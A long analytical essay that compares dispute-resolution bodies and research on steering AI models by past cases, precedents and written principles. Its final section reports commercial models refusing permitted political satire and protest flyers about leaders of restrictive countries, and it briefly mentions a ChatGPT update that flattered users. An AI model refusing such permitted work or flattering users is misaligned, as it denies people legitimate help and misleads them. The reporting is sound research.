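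By WIPO's account, panels now agree on most recurring questions. In the first edition of its digest, WIPO reported a consensus or clear majority on most of them and a diversity of views on the rest. O'Raghallaigh's *The domain-dispute bible updated* reports that the second edition took a year and a half and still explained several positions on which panels had not agreed. For the current edition, WIPO reviewed thousands of newer decisions and concluded that the previous edition's consensus positions had mostly stayed stable. WIPO is describing its own product, however, and panels might have settled these points without a digest. Free speech remains one of the harder areas. WIPO explains that panels accept unflattering criticism as a fair use of a domain name. If the name does not signal criticism, as one ending in "sucks" does, they look at all the circumstances to see whether the criticism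 is a pretext for commercial gain.

One of the earliest cases also grew into a doctrine. The holder of a domain name had put nothing on the website and did not answer the complaint, and the panel inferred from the nature of the trademark that he was targeting its owner. Later panels followed the decision, and lawyers now call the doctrine "passive holding". WIPO's current Overview restates the original test and explains how later panels have applied it. By contrast, anyone who wants to know the Board's position on manipulated media has to read the rulings in order and notice that the advice on distribution changed in 2026.

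Panels that agree on doctrine can still decide similar cases differently. CircleID's *Differing UDRP Decisions Show That Facts Matter* (2017) describes four complaints by the same American bank about the same trademark, HSA BANK. In all four, the domain holder had used the name for a page of paid links to competing services. The bank had won more than 30 earlier disputes but won only two of these. The article attributes the split to differences in the facts, which is also how a common-law judge would defend it. Adjibi and colleagues report complaints from earlier writers that identical facts often produce conflicting rulings, but they leave the consistency of panels' reasoning to future work. The evidence for consistency is therefore mostly WIPO's own judgment that panels tend to stay within the views it has summarised.

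### When one side picks the tribunal

Under the policy, the trademark owner chooses the provider, so a provider competing for cases could attract more of them if its panels favour trademark owners. Critics raised this objection soon after ICANN adopted the policy. Geist (2001), in *ICANN UDRP Study Raises Panelist Allocation Bias Concerns*, reviewed all 3,094 decisions up to July 2001. Complainants won just over 83 per cent of cases decided by a single panelist, whom the provider alone selects, and 60 per cent of those decided by three, over whose selection it has less control. Geist (2010), in *Study on NAF Domain Name Dispute Resolution Finds Disproportionate Panelist Allocation*, reported an update by Zak Muscovitch, who found that one panelist had handled nearly a tenth of the almost 10,000 cases at the National Arbitration Forum, now called Forum.

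Complainants win less often before three panelists than before one, but this can be explained without bias, because the parties pay for three when they expect a close case. The figures from Adjibi and colleagues support this explanation. Before one panelist, complainants won more than 95 per cent of cases at most providers when the domain holder did not reply, and more than 70 per cent at all but the smallest provider when the holder did. Before three, they won fewer than half of the cases in which the holder took part. Many holders who do not reply are plain cybersquatters, so a high win rate is weak evidence of bias. How providers allocate cases still matters for precedent, because if a provider gives a tenth of its cases to one person, that person's habits can look like settled law.

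Adjibi and colleagues looked for forum shopping by studying the law firms that file complaints, since these firms file far more often than most trademark owners do. They set aside firms that always or almost always used one provider. Of 218 firms that moved permanently from one provider to another, 62 did so directly after a loss. Another 291 firms kept alternating. For each of these, they trained a model to predict which provider the firm would choose, using factors such as the parties' locations, the number of names in dispute, the firm's recent win rate with each provider and the usual time to a decision. For 169 of the 291, the predicted chance of choosing a provider rose with the firm's past success there, with an average correlation of 0.35.

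Together the suspect firms filed 26,977 disputes, about a third of those in which a lawyer or agent represented the complainant. This figure is better read as an upper limit than as an estimate, because the researchers counted every dispute that a suspect firm filed, including those in which it may have picked the provider for its language or location. The past win rate was also one of the model's inputs, which makes a correlation with it easier to find, and a correlation of 0.35 leaves most of a firm's choices unexplained. But Klerman (2016), in *Forum Selling and Domain-Name Disputes*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method, finding that complainants choose providers because they are more likely to decide for the trademark owner, not for speed.

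He proposed giving both sides the list of providers and letting each strike out an equal number, so that a provider known for favouring either side would lose business. Adjibi and colleagues suggest random assignment, or three panelists for every dispute, which in their data added only about a week. ICANN has adopted none of these proposals. A body of case law can be consistent and still lean one way, as it would if every panel favoured trademark owners to the same degree. A report that WIPO published in 2025 with the Internet Commerce Association, which represents domain name investors, focuses more on the text of the decisions. Its recommendations, as listed in Petosevic's *WIPO and ICA Publish Final UDRP Report*, include a common section-by-section format for all providers and naming panelists who dissent, whereas the Board refuses to name its dissenters.

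### Appeals Centre Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to take a platform's decision to an out-of-court dispute settlement body certified by a national regulator. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Platforms pay the fees, and the service is free for users. Staff ask the platform for the disputed post and decide whether the platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions it makes with reference to human rights. The platform must engage with the process in good faith but does not have to follow the result.

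Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 24,000 disputes received in the year to March 2026, about 12,400 of them within its remit. The Centre made more than 10,200 decisions and took 65 days on average. The Board receives half a million appeals a year and publishes about 65 decisions. A user in Belgium who has lost a post is far more likely to get an answer from the Appeals Centre than from the Board.

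The Appeals Centre, however, decided most cases without reviewing the disputed post. When a platform does not send the post within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user by default, and it did so in 7,378 cases, or 72 per cent. It reviewed the post in only 2,907 cases, overturning the platform's decision in 1,714 and upholding it in 1,193. The 59 per cent overturn rate it publicises covers only these reviewed cases.

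Default decisions were most common for banned accounts. Users sent more than 14,000 requests about suspensions, of which over 5,000 were eligible, but platforms supplied enough material for a ruling in fewer than 150. Meta sent the material in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. Platforms sometimes replied that they could not find the post, or sent the text of the user's profile instead. Only Meta can bring a case about a banned account to the Board, whereas any EU user can bring one to the Appeals Centre, but the platform can still prevent a review there by sending nothing.

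Domain-name panels, by contrast, still require the trademark owner to prove its case when the holder of the name does not reply, and WIPO notes that a complaint that offers only bare assertions may fail. This rule makes sense there because the panel can see most of the evidence and a registrar will carry out its order. The Appeals Centre has neither advantage in an account case. A default ruling gives the user a formal win, but it cannot establish whether the ban was right, and a platform that ignores it loses little. The Appeals Centre reports receiving messages from frustrated users every week.

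Like the Board's reversal rate, the 59 per cent depends on which cases arrive, and campaign groups choose theirs deliberately. Three such groups, which monitor hate speech in Slovakia, Poland and the Balkan diaspora, brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 reviewed disputes about posts that platforms had left up, and the Appeals Centre sided with them 68 per cent of the time. Some differences between platforms are still informative. Among posts that users had reported as hate speech and platforms had left up, the Centre overturned TikTok's decisions in 83 per cent of cases and YouTube's in 58 per cent, though part of that gap could come from the platforms' different rules or from who reported the posts.

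Little of the reasoning reaches the public. The Appeals Centre sends each decision to the user and the platform, and its annual report describes a few cases in a paragraph or two. One case concerned a video of a newsreader announcing Russian missile launches against Ukraine, in which software had matched an added voice to her lips. The Appeals Centre found that the video used a trusted news source to mislead people on a matter of public importance, which broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content. TikTok still had the video online in mid-April. The summary gives the outcome but doesn't explain how obvious a fake must be before TikTok may leave it up. The Board has issued several rulings on manipulated media since February 2024, some of which divided its members.

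The Appeals Centre's staff may well decide similar cases the same way. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, a non-profit submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. The Appeals Centre had reviewed 20 of these disputes and overturned Meta in all of them. But these were easy cases under an explicit rule. For harder cases, outsiders have no published decisions to compare, and the Appeals Centre's rulings do not include general observations about policy. It plans to tell users and platforms more about its reasons, which would help the parties but would not by itself create precedents.

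Legal scholars have nevertheless begun to prefer this model. Chu's *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance* compares the Board with the bodies certified under the Act and concludes that the Act provides the sounder basis for legitimacy. Chu argues that the Board applies human rights law inconsistently, depends too much on Meta and cannot give most users a remedy, while the certified bodies have to satisfy an outside authority. She also thinks the certified bodies need a uniform framework for deciding cases and should, like the Board, publish their decisions, work with civil society and advise on policy.

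Her point about independence is strong, since Meta cannot dismiss anyone at the Appeals Centre. On remedies, the Appeals Centre's own figures are discouraging. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three campaign groups' disputes and knows of only a handful that they carried out, whereas Meta does restore or remove a post when the Board rules on it. Certification also leaves one weakness of the domain-name system in place. Under the Act, the user alone chooses which certified body will hear the dispute, so the body has the same reason to please complainants that Klerman identified in domain-name providers. The published figures do not show that this has affected its decisions, but with so few published reasons an effect would be hard to detect.

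### Wikipedia's arbitrators

Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee has decided disputes between the encyclopedia's volunteer editors since 2004. Editors elect its members, who are also volunteers. The committee takes cases as a last resort, after discussion and other attempts to settle the dispute have failed, and it rules on how editors have behaved, not what an article should say. Arbitrators vote in public, under their usernames, and vote separately on a ruling's principles, findings of fact, and remedies, which range from a warning to a ban.

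A ruling by Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee binds the editors it names, and administrators enforce it by blocking accounts. Under the site's arbitration policy, arbitrators may consider earlier decisions but need not follow them, and the committee may not use a case to create new policy.

For *Wikitruth Through Wikiorder* (2009), the law professors David Hoffman and Salil Mehra coded more than 250 rulings by Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee. They found that the committee did rule on editors' conduct and ignore the content of their disputes. The type of misconduct it found correlated strongly with the remedy it ordered. The committee rarely made peace between the parties. Its main effect, they argued, was to remove editors who did harm while keeping those who might still be useful.

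This is the best quantitative evidence of consistency for any body discussed here, even though this body's rulings have no formal weight as precedent. Consistency was probably easier because a small group of people decided case after case, saw the same few kinds of misconduct and chose from a short list of penalties. Reusing principles from earlier rulings, often in the same words, probably helped too. It gave those rulings influence that the policy did not require. The Board, by contrast, has a larger membership that rotates through panels of five, and its cases range from war footage to breast cancer.

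The study is of limited use for comparisons because the same arbitrators chose the remedies and wrote the findings. They could have settled on a ban first and then described the conduct to match, and findings and penalties would still be highly correlated. For a stricter test, someone would have to read the evidence independently and check whether editors who had done the same things received the same findings. The rulings also date from the committee's first years, when it heard far more cases than the handful it now takes each year.

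### The players' Tribunal

In 2011, Riot Games, the American company behind the online game *League of Legends*, began letting players judge abuse cases through a system called the Tribunal. When enough people had reported a player, the Tribunal gathered the reports and chat logs into a case file. Other players read the file and voted to punish or pardon, and Riot imposed any penalty. The company took the Tribunal offline in 2014.

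Nobody wrote an opinion, so each case left behind only a file and a vote count. In *STFU NOOB!* (2014), the computer scientists Jeremy Blackburn and Haewoon Kwak collected more than 10 million reports on 1.46 million accused players, along with the verdicts, and trained software to predict what the crowd would decide. It did well when the vote was overwhelming, and software trained on one region's verdicts worked reasonably well in other regions, so players in different parts of the world largely agreed on what counted as flagrant abuse. The results are much less informative about close votes, which are the cases where a moderator would want a precedent.

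Riot has said that it later used the players' judgments to train its automated enforcement. That gave the verdicts an influence that the Board's rulings lack, because software could apply their pattern to every game and not only to identical posts. But a player penalised by the software could not look up an earlier case and argue that theirs was different, because the votes recorded no reasons. Riot's accounts of how well the automated system worked rest on its own unpublished data.

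### The designs side by side

None of these bodies is bound by its own past decisions, so binding precedent cannot explain why some have developed clearer rules than others. Domain-name law has clear rules more because panels publish their reasons and answer the same three questions in every case, lawyers with money at stake search and cite those reasons, and WIPO writes down what panels have agreed. The Arbitration Committee and the Tribunal reached fairly consistent outcomes by putting narrow questions to the same small group and to a very large group, respectively. The Appeals Centre has enough cases to build a body of law but has not published the decisions it would need to do so.

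| | Domain-name panels | Appeals Centre Europe | Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee | Riot's Tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 116,341 disputes, 1999 to 2024 | Over 10,200 decisions in a year, 72% by default | Over 250 rulings in its early years; now a handful of cases a year | 1.46 million accused players in one dataset |
| Published reasons | Yes, for every panel decision | Short summaries of selected cases | Yes, with each arbitrator's votes | None, only verdicts |
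| Weight of earlier decisions | Not binding; panels aim for consistency and cite WIPO's Overview | No stated role | Not binding; arbitrators may consider them | None for voters; later used to train software |
| Binding force | Registrars carry out the decision unless the loser goes to court | None; platforms must engage in good faith | Binding on the editors named | Riot imposed the penalty |
| Who pays | Mostly the complainant | Platforms | Nobody; arbitrators are volunteers | Riot |
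| Evidence of consistency | Agreement on many doctrines, by WIPO's account; no measurement of like cases | None published | Penalties closely track findings | Verdicts predictable when the vote is lopsided |

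## Methods that steer AI systems by past cases

Riot's software learned from players' verdicts without their reasons. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also train a model on examples, or they can write general principles and train it to apply them.

The standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on examples. People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then trains the original model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Nobody has to define a vague aim such as helpfulness, but the comparisons record only preferences, so outsiders can't tell what values they reflect.

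Constitutional AI, a method from the developer Anthropic, replaces much of this labour by having an AI model make the comparisons using principles that people write. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, likens AI models to judges and the two training methods to rival theories of law. He sees advantages in principles because the public can read and debate a short list, and a developer can change one without collecting thousands of new comparisons.

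The drawback of broad principles is that they are vague. Anthropic's researchers trained a model on little more than the instruction to do what is good for humanity. According to Caputo, this model detected harm better than one trained on human feedback, though more specific principles gave the researchers finer control. The researchers warned that the method leaves the AI system to interpret "good for humanity", probably based on its training text.

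A principle leaves open how it applies to particular cases. Examples have the opposite drawback, because people have to infer the general rule from them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a father who takes off his hat on entering a church to show his son how to behave. The boy has to guess which features of the act matter, such as which hand his father uses.

### Building a repository of cases

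Varying examples one fact at a time can make them clearer. An OpenAI-funded team at the University of Washington designed a process for doing this. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried it on requests for legal advice.

They began with 33 "seed" questions that people might put to an AI system, many of them from a Reddit forum where users ask for legal help. One came from the owner of a free mobile game with millions of American players. The company sold users' data and showed them advertisements, and the owner asked what its legal strategy should be.

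In August 2023 the team held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, three or four at a time. For each question the experts considered five kinds of response: a warning that the question might break the rules, a refusal that recommends a professional, general advice, a specific answer that cites laws, and a follow-up question. They discussed which responses they would be comfortable with a member of the public receiving, and which facts, which the team calls key dimensions, affected their view. For the game company, these included whether it operated in states with privacy laws, whether children played, and whether its advertisers also collected data.

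GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, rewrote each seed question along one dimension at a time. For the game company, it wrote one version in which the advertisers collected no data, another in which they collected data separately, and a third in which they shared it with the company. Law teachers similarly change one fact in a hypothetical to see where a student's answer changes. The Oversight Board can't vary its cases this way, because it has to choose from the disputes people bring.

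Finally, the team planned to have members of the public rate each response to each case from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it was, how likely it was to harm them, and how likely it was to harm others who asked the same question. They could also correct invented cases that made no sense. Each finished entry would pair a question with a judgment of which responses suit it, and a model could use the entries when answering a new question.

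The process divides the work sensibly, since lawyers are more likely than the public to notice that an advertiser's data collection matters. The repository is separate from any one model, so a community could build its own and use it with several. But Feng and colleagues report no test of a model that uses the result, and they were still looking for a way to tell when they had enough judgments. Entries include ratings but omit the reasons for them, although the workshops produced many.

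### Case law grounding

Two members of the same team, Chen and Zhang (2025), have tested how well past decisions guide new ones. Their paper, *Case Law Grounding*, divides the method into three steps.

Software first converts each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieves the 15 past cases nearest to the new one. A person or a model then marks each of the 15 as a precedent or as not applicable. A case counts as a precedent if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision. Finally, the method derives the new decision from the decisions in the precedents. In the main version, the precedents are binding, so the decision-maker chooses which cases apply but must accept the decision that follows from them.

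The researchers tested the method on two tasks. In the first, participants decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities: r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their personal quarrels. The correct answer was whatever the community's moderators had done. In the second task, participants rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. The correct answer was the average rating from an earlier group of people. The researchers did this separately for people who had often seen toxic posts without being a target and for people who had also been targeted.

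The researchers recruited 35 people from the Reddit communities and 60 from a survey platform, to match the groups whose decisions they were trying to reproduce. Each person judged ten cases. Some worked from retrieved precedents and others from written rules, either the community's published rules or the instructions for rating toxicity. The researchers also ran both versions with OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo-preview, which considered each retrieved case in a separate prompt.

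| Group | Gain for people (points) | Gain for the model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, often seen but never targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, often seen and targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

The gains are the percentage-point differences in accuracy between using precedents and using written rules. Precedents led to higher accuracy in four of the five groups, for both people and the model.

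The researchers also asked the human participants to make their own final decisions after reviewing the precedents, which they were free to ignore. In the same four groups, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on written rules. Looking at similar cases did little there unless people had to follow the ones they had selected. The pattern reversed in r/AmItheAsshole, where free decisions were 20 points more accurate than those based on written rules, and binding ones gave no significant gain. Chen and Zhang suspect that its moderators tolerate more ambiguity than the other groups' moderators, which would leave less for precedents to settle.

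The number of retrieved cases mattered less. Accuracy levelled off at about three cases for one group, five for another, and a higher number for r/Games. It was erratic when the software retrieved only one or three cases.

These results have several weaknesses. The r/Coronavirus comparison between people rests on a single batch of ten comments, and its gain was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The researchers first described the method in 2023, and by 2026 newer models had long since replaced the one they tested. The definition of accuracy also favours precedents. If moderators regularly remove comments for a reason that their published rules omit, only their past decisions reveal the habit. This helps anyone who wants consistency, but the method would also copy any prejudice in those decisions.

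### Agreeing on cases

Copying past decisions accurately is useful if they are worth copying, but an AI company with users all over the world needs decisions that people with different values will accept. The main argument for using cases is that these people can agree on decisions more easily than on principles. Caputo takes this argument from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed that judges often agree on a result, and on a narrow reason for it, while disagreeing about anything deeper. Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". For example, two people might agree that an AI system should be more careful with a child than with an adult, one because children are easily hurt and the other because parents should decide what children learn.

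People have found it harder to agree on principles. Anthropic used Polis, an online deliberation tool, to ask about a thousand people to propose and vote on principles for an AI model, then drew up a list of 75. The participants fell into two groups that disagreed strongly on some proposals, including whether AI should put the common good before individual rights. The list reflected the majority's views, so the model trained on it would apply the majority's principles to everyone. Caputo hopes that agreement on cases would leave more room for minorities.

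Caputo also explains that a collection of cases cannot by itself show which similarities matter, because, as Sunstein wrote, "Everything is similar in infinite ways to everything else". In the Washington team's process, experts choose the dimensions, and Caputo objects that this excludes the views of everyone who was not in the room. Even with the dimensions settled, nobody can fully predict how a model will extend the examples to a new situation. More examples would help, but covering every possible distinction would take too many cases to be practical.

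Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher Caputo discusses, thought that examples make sense only in light of a value. Some people show piety by covering their heads in prayer and others by uncovering them, which would look contradictory to a learner who did not understand piety. Sunstein replies that broad principles can constrain a judge even less than examples do. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld compulsory sterilisation by appealing to the public welfare. Sunstein thinks that testing this principle against narrower ones would have left a judge less free to reach the result he wanted.

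Caputo proposes combining principles with cases. People would choose principles, and a model would write cases that tested them. People who had chosen different principles would then judge the same cases and explain their answers. If they reached the same result, that result would become a fixed point for the model. Higher-ranking principles, such as protection for minorities, would settle conflicts between the others.

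He wrote most of the essay in 2024, before he began working with the Washington team, and it presents no experiments. His premise that people agree more readily on cases than on principles is plausible but not always true. The Oversight Board's members share a human rights test, yet they disagreed about the faked video of the Scottish councillor. Without the experts, the public may also miss facts that a lawyer would notice.

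### A worked example

An invented example shows how much depends on which similarities between cases count. Suppose an AI system has three decided cases about reading other people's private messages. In the first, a father wanted to check his nine-year-old daughter's messages, with her knowledge, after a stranger had threatened her, and the decision was to help. In the second, a husband wanted to read his wife's messages secretly because he suspected an affair, and the decision was to refuse. In the third, a mother wanted to read her seventeen-year-old daughter's messages secretly because she was curious about a boyfriend, and the decision was to refuse.

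Now a mother asks for help reading her sixteen-year-old son's messages without his knowledge. An adult he has never met has been asking him to meet alone. The system compares her request with each precedent on four features, adds up the weights of the features that match, and follows the precedent with the highest total.

| Feature | Weight | New request | Nine-year-old | Wife | Seventeen-year-old |
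|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person asking is a parent | 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| There is a specific sign of danger | 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The reading would be secret | 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The other person is old enough to expect privacy | 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Decision | | ? | Help | Refuse | Refuse |
| Score | | | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Score if danger has a weight of 5 | | | 6 | 4 | 5 |

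With the first set of weights, the closest precedent is the seventeen-year-old's case, so the system refuses. If the weight on danger rises from 3 to 5 while the facts, precedents and method stay the same, the nine-year-old's case becomes the closest and the system helps.

The choice of features matters just as much. Without the feature about age, the original weights give the nine-year-old's case 4 points, the wife's 2 and the seventeen-year-old's 3, so the system helps. The way of combining precedents also matters. With age included, if all three cases vote in proportion to their scores, refusal wins by 9 to 4, and still wins by 9 to 6 after the weight of danger has risen. Danger would need a weight above 8 to change that vote. The result therefore depends on which features, weights and method of combining precedents people choose.

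Recorded reasons can help determine whether a past case applies to a new one. If the recorded reason for refusing in the seventeen-year-old's case is that nothing suggested she was in danger, the case has little bearing on the new request, where there is a sign of danger, and the system should probably help. If the recorded reason is that no parent should secretly read the messages of a child over fifteen, whatever they fear, the system should refuse. The facts and verdict are the same in both records, but the different reasons lead to opposite results. After the Boston bombing, Facebook executives restored a photograph without settling which of several possible reasons had decided the matter, which left moderators unsure how to apply the decision to other cases.

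Software that retrieves similar cases usually has no list of features to argue about. It compares embeddings, so the weights come from the training of a general-purpose model and nobody can read them. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a moderation system that uses this kind of similarity to make the decision itself. The platform's policy is contained in a library of decided cases instead of a written text, and the cases most similar to a new post vote on it with their labels. Each case has its own threshold for how similar a post must be before the case can vote, and the threshold is stricter for cases where the risk is only implied. The library also stores the reason for each decision, but only for later audits, so in the example above the seventeen-year-old's case would vote the same way whichever reason was on record. A platform could change its policy by changing the cases, without retraining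 the model.

### Rules and cases in newer models

A platform that uses a language model can change a rule by editing the text the model reads, but the model may not interpret that text the way the platform's moderators do.

One test, PluRule, uses pairs of comments from the same Reddit discussion, one of which broke a named rule of its community. The model must pick the broken rule or answer that no rule was broken, and always giving the second answer scores 50 per cent. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) reports published scores for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, of 55.0 per cent with only the comment and 57.7 per cent with the most helpful context. Both are only a little better than no moderation at all. The test may understate the model's ability somewhat, because it counts the other comment in each pair as acceptable, and moderators miss some violations.

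Mazzoni and Failla's own experiment tested the effect of adding past cases to written rules on two newer systems, Jev and Laya. Like a chatbot, each can take in rules and examples as ordinary text, but it returns a choice or a probability instead of writing an answer. The researchers gave each system the rules alone, then the rules with the five most similar past cases and their outcomes. They used PluRule and a set of 3,302 sentences labelled under Facebook's hate speech policy, which has 41 categories. The scores are the percentage of answers that were exactly correct, including the choice of rule.

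| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and cases | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7 | 65.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| PluRule's full test set | 48.4 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| Facebook's hate speech policy | 29.4 | 51.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |

Past cases helped Jev every time, but they clearly helped Laya only on the Facebook policy, where it had performed very poorly with the rules alone. It had flagged every sentence that broke the policy but seldom identified the right category.

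The researchers also tried past cases without the written rules. In the six large communities, Jev scored 72.5 per cent this way, its best result, but the task was easier because it only had to choose among the rules that appeared in the retrieved cases. Using the same method on the full test set, it scored 58.3 per cent, mostly by clearing acceptable comments. It named the right rule for only about a quarter of the comments that broke one.

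In another comparison, the researchers replaced the names of the Facebook categories in the past cases with arbitrary codes. Jev scored 52.5 per cent with the codes and 50.9 per cent with the real names, so it had evidently learned from the pattern of similar sentences and did not need the names. Learning this way is useful for predicting outcomes, but it is quite different from how a judge applies a precedent.

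Jev's stated confidence could help a platform decide which posts to send to human reviewers. When Jev used past cases to sort posts from the social network Bluesky into safe and unsafe, it was highly confident about 72 per cent of them and right about 94 per cent of those. With Reddit rules in the six large communities, it was highly confident about 45 per cent and right about 80 per cent of those. Laya's confidence was much less useful.

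### When the recorded verdict is wrong

These experiments treated the past decisions as correct. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested what happens when they are wrong. They had models decide requests for refunds, warranty repairs and insurance payments under written policies, with three similar past cases attached. Then they changed either the verdicts or the facts recorded for those cases.

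One of the researchers first paraphrased nine public policies, including those of Steam, Airbnb and the US tax authority, and wrote 310 borderline requests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, decided each one four times, with the request and policy unchanged. It approved 65 of them on some tries and denied them on others.

Two other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, each decided a second set of 34 close calls under invented policies twice. Each gave the same answer both times on 32 of them, so a text that is ambiguous to one model may be clear to another. DeepSeek approved about 54 per cent of these requests when it answered at once and 25 per cent when it reasoned first. Publishing a policy for a model therefore doesn't fix how the model will apply it.

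In one case, a customer asked Steam, an online game shop, to refund a game he had bought nine days earlier and played for three hours. An update had removed the cooperative mode advertised on the game's Steam page. Steam guarantees refunds only for games played for less than two hours and reviews other requests individually. DeepSeek was shown three past cases that were nearly identical to this one, but each had a good reason for refusal. One customer wanted a refund for in-game currency, which the policy excludes, another had been banned for cheating, and the third had played for 120 hours. When these cases were recorded as denied, DeepSeek denied the new request in all six tries. When they were recorded as approved, it approved the request in all six, citing "similar past cases".

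Across the 65 requests, changing the recorded verdicts from denial to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 42 percentage points on average, and Luna's by 33. On the invented policies, the effect was between 31 and 54 points for all three models. The prompt had told the models to decide by applying the written criteria. People in Chen and Zhang's study gained little from precedents they were free to ignore. These models were also free to ignore the precedents, but they often followed them even when the recorded verdict contradicted the policy. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but a developer should not assume that telling a model to treat precedents as guidance will limit their influence.

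The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the researchers removed the verdicts, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26 points lower beside cases that deserved approval than beside cases that deserved denial. For example, three hours of play may look excessive when the three customers in the past cases all played for less than two. Distinguishing cases like this can be good legal reasoning, so the researchers checked whether it brought the model closer to the right answer. Three people judged 40 of the requests from the policy alone. The approval rate fell by about 25 points on requests they would have approved and 23 points on those they would have denied, so the drop was not simply a correction of the model's errors.

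As a result, even accurately recorded precedents could mislead. DeepSeek approved 55 per cent of the requests when it had no past cases, but only 44 per cent when it had three correctly approved ones. Yao and colleagues gave it only facts and verdicts, as in the other experiments described here, so the model had to work out why each earlier customer had succeeded. A stated reason, such as "approved because the customer had played for under two hours", might help it see that the new request was different, or might strengthen the contrast.

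The recorded verdicts had much less influence when the cases were less alike. When the researchers attached cases based on a different request under the same policy, changing the verdicts moved approval by only 9 points, which was not clearly different from zero. The facts still had an effect of 22 points. Wrong verdicts are therefore most dangerous in near-duplicates, which are also the cases retrieval software is built to find. The Colombian police cartoon in Meta's image bank caused harm in a similar way, though a language model might detect the mistake.

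The researchers tried to protect the model by having a second model decide each retrieved case again from its facts, and showing the new verdict in place of the stored one. When a random quarter of the stored verdicts were wrong, DeepSeek's decisions shifted about 18 points towards the errors if it used the records directly, and at most 10 points with the check. When the errors were in the cases that the search ranked highest, the shift without the check was about 40 points. The checking models also made mistakes, and on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, the check reduced the problem by 31 to 50 per cent, short of their 70 per cent target. Removing the verdicts worked about as well against random errors, but less well against errors in the top-ranked cases.

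## What the platform record implies for bodies that would judge AI behaviour

Every method of steering a model by past cases needs somebody to decide the cases. AI developers now do this themselves. They publish a general account of how their models should behave, train the models on it and settle hard questions internally, much as Facebook did before it had an oversight board.

### Codes without a public docket

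The best-known behaviour documents are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. OpenAI first published the Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times since. It illustrates many of its principles with invented requests, pairing a good answer with a bad one. Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of principles, some taken from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026 the company published a much longer text that explains its reasons.

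The invented requests serve partly as precedents, because they show how the drafters would apply a principle to particular facts. But the drafters also choose the facts, nobody argues the other side, and the company can drop an example from the next version without explaining what was wrong with it. The worked examples of threats in Facebook's leaked manual had the same weakness. Neither company appears to publish reasoned decisions on individual complaints about its models. The closest they come is an occasional explanation after an embarrassment, as in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. A user who thinks a model has broken its developer's rules can complain only to the developer.

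On a Lawfare podcast, Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer who sits on the Oversight Board, compared the Board's work to judicial review, with Meta's Community Standards as the statutes. A behaviour document could play the same role for an AI model, but nobody outside the AI company has the job of applying it. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) credit fellow Board member Suzanne Nossel with the point that Claude's constitution has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise the rights of Claude's users.

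Anthropic does have an outside check of another kind, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission. Directors appointed by the trust now form a majority of the company's board. Yoshino and Lemos call the trust "genuinely innovative", but they object that its governing agreement is secret, that its trustees serve only one-year terms, and that shareholders can override it under powers few people understand. The trust influences who runs Anthropic, but it does not decide whether Claude should have refused a particular request.

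### The Board tests ten models

In July 2026 the Oversight Board tried judging AI systems itself. Its cases on government pressure had raised the question of whether models' answers reflect national laws against criticising leaders. It sent requests to ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using the standard interfaces that Google and Microsoft sell to businesses. The servers were mainly in the United States and the requests came from an Australian internet address, so a model that refused was not complying with a law in the user's location.

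The prompts asked for protest flyers and for limericks mocking the leaders or ruling parties of ten countries. The Board sorted the countries into restrictive and permissive using rankings by Freedom House, an American organisation that grades political freedom. AEI's *Chilling Political Dissent* lists China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey among the restrictive countries and the United States, Britain and Japan among the permissive ones. On average the models refused 34 per cent of requests about restrictive countries and 14 per cent of those about permissive ones. They refused 45 per cent of requests about China. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports, for example, that Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader.

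The Board also asked the models whether people should support a government or protest against it. Refusal rates did not differ significantly between permissive and restrictive countries, but models were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments and more likely to advise against protests in restrictive countries. When they advised against protests, they usually cited the danger to protesters and seldom expressed approval of the government.

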